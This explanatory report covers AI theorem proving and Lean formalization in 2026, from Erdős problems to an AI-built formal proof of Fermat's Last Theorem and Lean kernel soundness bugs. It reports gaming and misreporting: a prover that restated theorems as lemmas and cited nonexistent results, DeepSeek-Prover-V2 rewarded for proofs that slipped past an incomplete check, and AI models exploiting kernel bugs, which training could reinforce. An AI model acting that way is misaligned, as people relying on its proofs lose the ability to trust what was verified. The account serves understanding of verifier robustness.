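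A second version can also send unfinished subgoals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A third version keeps a shared pool of partial proofs and builds on the best of them. Lean can't rank these because it rejects every unfinished proof, so a cheaper Gemini model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty and gives them ratings like those used in chess. These ratings guide the search, but only Lean can accept a finished proof. The full agent combines the pool with AlphaProof.

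The team ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then, and stopped after 3,000 sessions if it had no proof. It proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the computing spent on the other 344.

One of the problems the agent solved was Problem 125, open since 1996. Let *A* be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether the sums *a* + *b* always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*, once *N* is large. They don't, because powers of 3 and powers of 4 sometimes nearly coincide. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of *A* below 243 is 121, and the largest member of *B* below 256 is 85, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The agent's proof uses closer and closer coincidences to thin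 out the sums until their share comes arbitrarily near zero.

In one run on this problem, the model guessed that the answer was no and split the proof into subgoals. AlphaProof proved all but one. The model judged the remaining subgoal too big and broke it up, with one lemma about finding nearly equal powers and another about the gaps they cause. AlphaProof then proved everything in under three minutes.

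The team also had Gemini translate 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that passed a human check for faithful translation and novelty.

Afterwards Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the other versions on the nine Erdős problems to find out which parts had mattered. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on problem 125 and one other, but cost roughly twice as much on the rest. AlphaProof by itself solved none, nor did the basic agent with smaller Gemini models.

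This is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialized training on Lean's proof checks was the main source of progress. AlphaProof had 180,000 TPU-days of such training and preparation, yet it failed on problems that a general model in a simple loop could solve. But the team chose the nine problems because the full agent had solved them, so nobody knows how the basic agent would have done on the other 344. The team credits both the stronger model and the compiler's feedback, but the experiment can't separate their effects because it didn't include a run of Gemini 3.1 Pro without Lean.

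### Aletheia: open problems in English

Aletheia, which DeepMind presented in February 2026, does not need a formal statement. It uses Gemini Deep Think in three roles. A generator writes a solution in English, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser repairs the solution or sends the generator back to the start.

DeepMind ran it on 700 problems that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier rejected most of the output, and human experts then graded what remained. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous mathematics research*, give the outcome for the 200 candidate solutions on which the experts reached a verdict:

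| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

Liu counts four open problems that Aletheia solved autonomously in this study. For most of the other meaningfully correct solutions, an answer was already in the literature.

Aletheia's 6.5% is a share of the answers that had already passed its own verifier, so comparing it with Nexus's 2.5% (9 of 353) doesn't show that English works better. As a share of the 700 problems, thirteen is 1.9% and four is 0.6%.

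Even the corrected figures measure different things. Nexus's 353 statements include variants and separate parts of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, who runs the database, trace Nexus's nine successes to seven problems and count only four of those as unambiguously resolved. Nexus also used a newer model and started after other AI systems had solved some of the easier problems. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the model, tools, budget and human help with any such result. Both studies used Gemini on Erdős problems, but they have little else in common in these respects.

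The studies do allow a comparison of how much work the experts had to do. They had to grade 200 of Aletheia's solutions to find 13 useful ones, or about 15 for each useful solution. With Nexus, Lean rejected every failed proof of an Erdős problem, and the experts only had to confirm that the formal statements matched the problems. Screening Aletheia's output with Lean could have spared the experts from grading most of the 137 flawed solutions.

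It would not have caught the other 50, because a correct proof of the wrong statement passes. Nexus had the same problem. It proved two Erdős statements under one definition of "density", then had to prove them again when the team settled on a more suitable one. It also solved a version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green with real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved in Lean that it worked.

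### Lean's part in the results of 2026

The Erdős problems that Nexus solved were mostly minor. For several of the most important results, Lean seems to have been used only after the proof was found. This suggests that formal search has not been the main driver of progress.

In May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had proposed that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs at distance exactly 1 grows barely faster than *n*. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation of it. The Lean version reached the Lean Eval leaderboard only in July.

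On 1 August OpenAI released solutions or substantial progress on ten open problems, from sphere packing to group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model first found the arguments, at a total token cost of roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument in Lean afterward.

Of the Erdős problems that AI has solved, Adamczewski and Bloom single out three as famous in their fields, and call the solution of these three a watershed. One is the unit distance conjecture, and the other two were among the ten advances. According to the published account, each complete argument came before its Lean proof.

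The proof also came before the Lean formalization for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September an OpenAI system proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth external force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a much weaker model than the one that found the proof, then took another 17 hours to formalize it. The agents could run code during the search, so some of them may have already used Lean to test individual steps.

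Lean affected the publication of these results more visibly than their discovery. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, released three results that Lean had verified and held back a fourth because its verification was still running. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes Lean as a new kind of time-stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before they have written it up for readers. The Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme example. Liu reports that Alpöge, working with Claude, released the proof in November as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper.

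A proof of VP ≠ VNP followed three days later. The result implies that a matrix's permanent has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. An internal Claude model found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours after Anthropic's. OpenAI's proof took a different route and came with about 440,000 lines of Lean, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026). It is unclear from either account whether the Lean code helped in the search.

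In the latest case, in December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. OpenAI gave two proofs. One uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, and the other counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. The next day, Morrison (2026) noted in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that only the monopole proof had a Lean version. Morrison, who had helped invent the method behind the Khovanov proof, invited others to help formalize that proof.

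The Lean proof covers the existence of a counterexample but not the papers' further claims, such as that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. OpenAI had not run the Lean and Comparator checks when it posted the files, according to 杨's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026). A separate public build then confirmed that Lean accepts the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The Khovanov proof had no Lean version, so the model evidently produced at least one long research argument without a complete formal check to guide it.

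| Result | Date in 2026 | When Lean came in |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (OpenAI) | May | Two months after the announcement |
| Ten advances (OpenAI) | August | After the arguments were complete |
| Forced Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | September | After the proof; some use in the search is possible |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | November | By publication; role in the search unclear |
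| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic, then OpenAI) | November | By publication; role in the search unclear |
| Smooth Poincaré (OpenAI) | December | By publication, for one of the two proofs |

### Does writing Lean help to find proofs?

When Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, it added that writing Lean "seems to help Claude prove novel results". Claude had formalized many of its recent results in parallel with the proofs, and it appeared to use the partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations. One result from that period came in August, when Claude raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, and Claude also supplied a formal proof, as reported in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*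 (2026).

The observation is plausible, and the failures of AlphaProof Nexus suggest how Lean might help. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined its best unfinished proofs, they found that the agent had often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. In other cases it relied on lemmas that it described as established results from the literature but that didn't exist. Either move could look like progress in an English proof, but in Lean each left a `sorry`, so the agent could not mistake the attempt for a success.

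But Anthropic is right to say "seems", because it did not publish a comparison of Claude with and without Lean on the same problems. A model that can formalize its partial results may simply be a stronger model.

Lean can also hold a model back. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark of 68 conjectures drawn from Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Models had to settle each one in Lean for at most $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and four other models solved none. The problems are very hard, so low scores are unsurprising, but Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability. A model might find a correct argument that depends on a standard theorem missing from Mathlib. It would then have to prove that theorem in Lean, which could cost more than finding the argument.

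The experiment with Numina-Lean-Agent on the 2025 Putnam also suggests that Lean's feedback is a poor substitute for a mathematical idea, since Claude solved far more problems once Gemini could supply proofs in English.

In line with this evidence, many groups now use one model to find a proof in English and another system to formalize it. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several minor Erdős problems and Aristotle wrote the proofs in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats finding and verifying proofs as separate stages from the start. Its agents formalized all seven main theorems from two recent papers covering four Erdős problems.

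The balance between proofs found with Lean and without it probably depends on how well Mathlib covers the field. Nexus did best in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is mature and problems break up easily into lemmas. In such fields a model can test a lemma in Lean almost as soon as it produces one. Where Mathlib lacks the definitions, the model has to work in English, whether or not Lean would have helped.

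### What the laboratories have not published

Lean's role in training is much harder to judge than its role in the search. OpenAI does not mention Lean rewards in its accounts of the ten advances or the Navier–Stokes proof, but it explains almost nothing about how the models were trained. A model that writes its proofs in English may have learned some of its care with details by training on millions of Lean problems. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was trained this way, the basic Nexus agent's success is partly due to formal rewards.

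Even the word "formal" can be ambiguous. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5.2 had spent about 12 hours on a physics problem and produced a "formal proof" of a formula. Lean users discussing the post in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics* (Huschenbeth, 2026) could not tell whether "formal proof" meant a proof in Lean, a proof in another proof assistant or just a careful argument.

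Adamczewski and Bloom list other omissions that make announcements a weak basis for comparing methods. Laboratories publicize their successes but often don't report failures, costs or how much mathematicians guided the work. Outsiders also can't tell how much of a solution was already in the training data, and sometimes the laboratory can't either. OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents had not seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. But it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

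A laboratory could settle the question by training two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing, one with rewards from Lean and the other with rewards from an English grader like DeepSeek's. Both copies would then attempt new problems in English, and human referees would mark their answers. No laboratory has published such an experiment at the scale of a leading model.

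## Fermat's Last Theorem: formalization done by AI in eleven days

AlphaProof's translator put only the statements of problems into Lean. In 2026 AI systems began to formalize whole proofs, from sources hundreds of pages long, and it became much easier to make known mathematics checkable. The best-known case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard had five years of funding to formalize part of a proof in Lean. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized a complete proof in eleven days.

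### The human project

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave Buzzard £1 million for work from October 2024 to September 2029. He chose a newer proof than Wiles's, one that uses later ideas of Khare, Wintenberger, Kisin and others, according to Lean FRO's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The newer proof uses objects that number theorists work with today, and he promised the funder to add such objects to Mathlib and to produce a document in which people could explore the modern proof.

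In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's result, Buzzard explains that his aim was to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s; he did not promise a complete formalization. The plan for this first phase alone is 86 pages long. After six months, *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) reported that the work had exposed gaps in some old mathematics. In April 2026, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026) still presented autoformalization as something that might help "further along the line".

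### From single theorems to textbooks

In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. used its system Gauss to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. The formalization has about 25,000 lines of Lean, according to the company's announcement as quoted on the link blog skybrian. Hales calls this only a "quasi-autoformalization", because people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck.

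Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, then showed how simple the set-up could be. He gave a coding agent running ChatGPT a standard topology textbook and a proof checker. A script typed the same short prompt whenever the agent had been idle for a minute, which Urban thinks happened 1,000 to 2,000 times. The agent wrote about 130,000 lines in two weeks, for roughly $100 in subscription fees. It wrote them in Megalodon, a proof assistant that few people use, so the method did not depend on Lean or Mathlib. The agent needed supervision because it sometimes wrote a special case where the book had a general definition, and it once threw away 9,000 lines of its own work. By April another project had covered all 39 sections of the same book in Isabelle, with about 83% of the interaction automated, according to *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026).

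In March, Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. The AI wrote about 500,000 lines, which were then pruned to 200,000. Human experts had set up the project and done the early work.

That month a team at Meta also finished formalizing a graduate combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages. About 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 produced 130,000 lines of Lean in a week (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). Some agents drafted statements, others proved them, and others reviewed the results before they entered the shared code.

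The agents coordinated badly at times. Three of them independently defined the same data type. Two others wrote different, incorrect definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, an operation on tables of numbers that the book takes five pages to define. When a lemma happened to be true for a wrong definition, the proving agents proved it anyway.

In May the Meta group extended the approach to 26 textbooks. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting 500,000-line library, ATLAS, and concludes that formalizing the core of graduate mathematics is now economically feasible.

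### The Fermat run

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, started the attempt on Fermat. The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, which works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. The numbers then define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve.
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain system of symmetries attached to this curve does not break up into simpler ones.
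3. Wiles's argument, which he completed with Richard Taylor, shows that the curve is modular. This means that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great many symmetries.
4. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then implies that a modular form of a particularly simple kind exists. There are no forms of that kind, so there was no solution in the first place.

Buzzard notes that the new code covers prime exponents from 17 up. An earlier human formalization had already dealt with the smaller ones.

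The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic says these attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The effort succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, an open platform from Peng's group.

Prove2Me (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores each theorem as a separate "card", with the statement in one file and the proof in another. In the earlier example, the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n, DeepSeek's method left the subgoals "2 divides n³ − n" and "3 divides n³ − n" as `sorry`s inside one proof. On Prove2Me, each subgoal would be its own card. An agent can submit a proof of the main theorem that imports both statements, and Lean accepts it before anyone has proved either. Other agents can then prove the two statements without downloading the main theorem.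 Once both proofs are in, the platform marks the main theorem as proved.

This arrangement dealt with three difficulties:

- **Deciding what to do next.** The cards form a graph that shows which statements depend on which and which are still open. An agent that has lost its memory of earlier work can read the state of the project from the graph.
- **Compiling.** When a file changes, Lean normally recompiles everything that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. If other files import only the statement, a new proof doesn't affect them. Nobody can edit a statement after submission either, so a finished proof can't lose its footing.
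- **Finding earlier results.** Each card has a description in ordinary language, and agents search these descriptions before they add a statement.

Agents can also submit disproofs. In one of the platform's earlier projects, an agent disproved a lemma that another had proposed, and the proposer then submitted a corrected version that added the missing boundary condition.

The run began on 7 August. People occasionally set priorities ("Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority"), but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They consistently overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem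 in Lean*, which includes excerpts from Claude's reasoning, shows how the agents caught each other's mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing through a case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to use the lemma.

The last card closed at 10 p.m. on 17 August. By then the agents had proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them. Because the platform checks each card separately, the team still had to confirm that the cards fit together, and in particular that the reasoning wasn't circular. They recompiled every card and then built the whole proof as one Lean project, which depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted it. Buzzard ran Comparator himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat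 by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, which only defined a convenient tactic.

The evidence doesn't establish The Next Web's conclusion that Prove2Me was the only thing that changed between failure and success. Anthropic has not published a comparison that holds the model and everything else fixed, and Chen and colleagues admit that their case studies can't separate the effect of the platform from that of stronger models. But Meta's agents had similar coordination problems on a much smaller project, so fixing coordination was very likely necessary.

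### What the run cost

The agents produced about 6 billion output tokens with an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Customers pay $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At that price,

$$6{,}000 \text{ million tokens} \times \$50 \text{ per million} = \$300{,}000.$$

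The price has since dropped. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $40, which would make the same output cost $240,000.

This leaves out input tokens, the text that the agents read. Agents read far more than they write, because they go over the files and their own earlier steps again and again. In Meta's textbook project they read about 148 tokens for each one they wrote, and output accounted for only $14,000 of an estimated $100,000. If the Fermat run had the same proportions, its full price would be

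$$\$300{,}000 \times \frac{100}{14} \approx \$2.1 \text{ million}.$$

The true cost may well be lower. About half of Meta's input went to agents that never finished because of technical faults, and Anthropic doesn't pay list price for its own model. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant (roughly $1.3 million), but the estimates don't settle this because the grant falls between them. The run certainly saved time. It also assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, whereas Buzzard's plan took for granted results known by the late 1980s.

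| Project | Lines | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, by hand (finished 2014) | 500,000 | 20 work-years | $2 million, at an assumed $100,000 per work-year |
| Topology textbook, Urban (January 2026) | 130,000 | 2 weeks | $100 in subscriptions |
| Combinatorics textbook, Meta (March 2026) | 130,000 | 1 week | $100,000 |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms, Prove2Me (summer 2026) | 151,000 | 13 days | $400 in subscriptions |
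| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic (August 2026) | 13 million | 11 days | $300,000 to $2.1 million |

Cost per page of the source is a better measure than cost per line, which is misleading because machine-written proofs are so padded. By Hales's old rule of one week per textbook page, a page cost about $2,100 in labour. Meta paid around $200 a page. Buzzard says that the Fermat run covered thousands of pages of literature, so even the higher estimate of its cost comes to about $1,000 a page or less, for much harder material.

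The subscription prices show what an individual now has to pay, but they are not comparable with the others because a flat monthly fee may not cover the computing a heavy user consumes. Three people at Anthropic took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes), using Prove2Me and their personal subscriptions. Columbia's DAPLab, the laboratory behind Prove2Me, counts 186 projects on the platform.

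### Why the proof can't go into Mathlib

At 13 million lines, the proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Buzzard recounts on Xena that his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof still took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Sebastian Ullrich, the co-developer of Lean 4, counted 60,475 files with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 8,312 files and a median of 186 lines in Mathlib (Ullrich, 2026). He thinks the difference is probably due to giving each theorem its own file.

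Two weeks after the run, the team asked Claude what would keep the proof out of Mathlib. Anthropic published the answer, which is unsparing:

- The proof has no comments, because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping and the team stripped them out before release.
- Roughly two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Prove2Me's search covered the cards, but the proofs also contain about 533,000 helper lemmas that other cards could not use.
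- The major theorems are restricted to the cases that the argument needs. The documentation warns readers not to cite the code's "Ribet" or "Mazur" as formalizations of the general theorems.
- An upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, meant changing 26% of the files that contain the main theorems' proofs. Most of those needed individual repair.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Its statement uses only whole-number arithmetic from Mathlib, so an odd definition in the middle of the proof can't weaken it. The problem is reusing parts of the proof elsewhere. For example, a number theorist who needs Ribet's theorem for a different curve can't apply the version in the code.

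Even tidy AI code would have to wait for review. Mathlib had around 3,000 open proposals in September, about twice as many as in 2025, and it does not accept reviews by AI. Most of Buzzard's job therefore remains. He is adding general definitions to Mathlib that human reviewers have approved, and he doubts that Anthropic will write the guide to the modern proof. He says he learned essentially no mathematics from the run, since he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right.

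### Libraries written by AI

Such code can go into two projects outside Mathlib. Tau Ceti, which Lean FRO launched in July 2026, is a single connected library like Mathlib and builds on it. AI agents write and review the code. People write the roadmaps, which set out what the library should contain, and the rules that the AI reviewers apply. *TauCeti*, the library's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, lists nine packages that use it.

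Lean Pool is closer to an archive. It accepts finished formalizations by people or AI systems and mostly leaves them independent of each other. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) counted 211 projects and 3.2 million lines in September, and by late November the collection had 406 projects and 14.9 million lines. A submission must formalize a known result and may not contain `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. AI agents then keep it working as Lean and Mathlib change.

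Lean Pool needs considerable upkeep. One upgrade stopped 100 of 143 projects from compiling and another stopped 97 of 191, though the smallest upgrade broke only 3 of 148. (AI wrote nearly all of the paper, including the part that gives these figures.) Someone else had proposed a library that would delete every file that failed to compile after an upgrade and leave interested agents to restore them. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman objected that large parts of the library would keep disappearing, and Lean Pool's record supports this objection. The blogger would rather put a `sorry` in the broken proofs.

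Ilin argues for AI-maintained libraries on the grounds that Mathlib grows too slowly. He says that strict human review holds its growth to a linear rate, and Gloeckle and colleagues also describe its recent growth as roughly linear. Line counts suggest some acceleration, from about 330,000 lines a year between the end of 2021 and autumn 2025 to about 500,000 in the following year. Even that is far too slow for Gloeckle and colleagues' goal of stating most modern research theorems, which they estimate would take the contents of 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At Meta's price of $100,000 per book, this would cost $100 million to $1 billion. They expect that better organization alone could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten.

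The case against is that AI reviewers may not judge well enough whether a definition means what mathematicians think it means. Lean Pool's AI review service approved most submissions, but nobody has independently measured its accuracy, and the project has since paused the service. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the formal statements that an AI had proved were faithful to the originals. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, on which a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups now relies.

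Prove2Me reduces the amount a person has to check. Before a project opens, a person must confirm its main theorem, the definitions behind it and a few milestone lemmas, one at a time. An AI agent that has not seen the source translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, so the person can compare the translation with the source. Agents may then add any number of lemmas without human review.

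This suggests that AI-written libraries can already replace reviewed ones as a source of proofs, because the kernel rejects wrong lemmas and an odd definition can't affect a conclusion stated without it. But people also rely on libraries for the definitions they need to state new theorems, and an error in a definition carries into every statement that uses it, so someone still has to read the definitions. Mathlib requires people to approve every definition, and Prove2Me requires this for the definitions behind a project's main theorem, whereas Tau Ceti leaves the review of its code to AI.

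### What the agents built on, and what they added

The Fermat run depended on years of human work. Mathlib supplied its foundations and the statement of the theorem, and the agents adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and the earlier project on small exponents. The agents then wrote much of what Mathlib lacked, including Hecke algebras, modular curves and their Jacobians, and Néron models. Several of these objects also belong to the Langlands programme. Buzzard had said in February that nobody could yet state the programme's problems in Lean.

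Mathlib, which people built for their own use, made AI provers possible, and these provers are now expanding the range of mathematics that Lean can check. The expansion is uneven because most of the new definitions are too narrow for general use. Claude suggested that people use its files as a worked reference for writing proper versions for Mathlib. Buzzard hopes AI will soon formalize new research as it appears, which would show how many papers rely on results that are "known to the experts" but that no one has written down.

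Others want to formalize mathematics much faster. Four days after Anthropic's announcement, Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to turn all known mathematics into formal code. The project asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. At the Fermat run's estimated price of 2 to 16 cents a line, these would cost between $20 billion and $160 billion.

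## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: when the checker is wrong

Nobody will read 13 million lines of Lean, let alone a trillion, so people who rely on a proof that long are relying on the kernel that checks it. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a proof of a false statement.

The Collatz conjecture is about a simple procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and mathematicians had failed to settle it for nearly a century.

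On 25 July the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean listed no axioms behind it. The official kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could also have proved the conjecture. De Moura pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to the Lean team's postmortem, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

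### What the two checkers missed

The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's rules, and concerned definitions of new types. Lean users define a type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Such a definition is "nested" because the type being defined appears inside another type, here the type of lists. To handle it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type with the list written out.

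Some types take an argument that none of their parts use. When the kernel wrote out such a type, it dropped the unused argument before checking it. An expression that broke the typing rules could therefore go unchecked there, which was enough to derive a contradiction.

Ordinary Lean code can't reach this gap, because the part of Lean that translates it for the kernel checks those arguments first. Kumar's file used a metaprogram, code that runs while Lean processes the file, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

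Nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel never looked at, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda did not verify the name of a structure's type when an expression took a component out of the structure, as `h.left` takes the first half of a pair. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so Nanoda accepted the disproof only in an out-of-date version.

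Oddly, one proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

### A summer of soundness bugs

In March, Lean's kernel had seemed more reliable than that of Rocq, the older proof assistant. A search with Claude's help found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel but no proof of a contradiction in Lean's official kernel.

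By the time of the Collatz proof, Lean had already needed one repair that month. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin with finding a soundness bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. More repairs followed in August. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list a dozen changes to the kernel and related checks, five of which fix definite soundness bugs:

| Fix | What was wrong | Could a false proof get past Comparator with only the official kernel? |
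|---|---|---|
| First released 22 July | Some definitions could contain variables that nothing had introduced | No |
| First released 28 July | Unused arguments in nested types escaped checking (the Collatz bug) | Yes |
| 10 August | The kernel overlooked that some types could turn out to be statements | Yes |
| 10 August | A user's names could clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types | No |
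| 10 August | A fault in Lean's module system | No |

The bugs marked "No" matter less because exploiting them requires hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already make Lean accept a bad proof by more direct means.

After the August release, Lean's release candidate of 21 August 2026 again made the kernel stricter about type definitions. Another fix was for a bug in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from that bug, and Nanoda caught both, according to Lean's release notes. But the same notes describe another false proof that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda accepted.

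De Moura expects this to continue. Brossard (2026) quotes him in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

### What a flawed checker does to training

Kumar's disproof claimed to settle a famous problem, so people looked at it closely. During training, nobody looks at most of the proofs.

Suppose a model finds a working exploit once in ten million attempts. A mathematician using the model would probably never see it. A training run of 100 million attempts would reward it about ten times, and each reward would make the exploit more likely. The effect is strongest on statements that have no valid proof, such as a problem mistranslated into a false statement. Only an exploit can earn the reward on these, so GRPO makes the exploit more likely and failed attempts less likely. A bug in the kernel would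 be worse, because the model could use the same exploit on every other problem.

The best-documented case in a trained prover is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025. Some of its "proofs" used only ordinary tactics, including `apply?`, which searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal. A bug in Lean kept the theorems being proved from reaching the kernel. Lean reported no error, but it also didn't add them to its record of proved results. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, points out that Lean users had thought this could happen only if somebody put a metaprogram before the theorem.

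By early May, Lean users were discussing the faulty proofs on their public forum, so the exploit came to light after DeepSeek had published its results. Many thought DeepSeek should have used lean4checker, which runs compiled proofs through the kernel again. Rute explains that this would not have helped, because lean4checker did not check that the theorem was there.

Bailey wondered in the same discussion whether the exploit had damaged the model or only inflated its scores. A user called GasStationManager, who had written a checking tool called SafeVerify, thought it had damaged the model. The model had probably learned to use the trick in similar situations, and with a stricter checker it could have learned a correct proof instead. This seems right, though nobody in the discussion had measured the effect.

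Rute also gives a trick that needs no bug. A Lean file can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication and then prove "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts this, because 1 × 0 is 0. The official tools at the time did not flag the file, and the printed theorem looked like a false statement about addition.

### Axiom checks

The easiest defence is to list the axioms that a proof depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how this can help. The security company found a Lean function for cutting up strings of text that, for a certain input, returned an empty string by its logical definition but the whole original string when compiled. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, which yielded a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor showed blue check marks for it.

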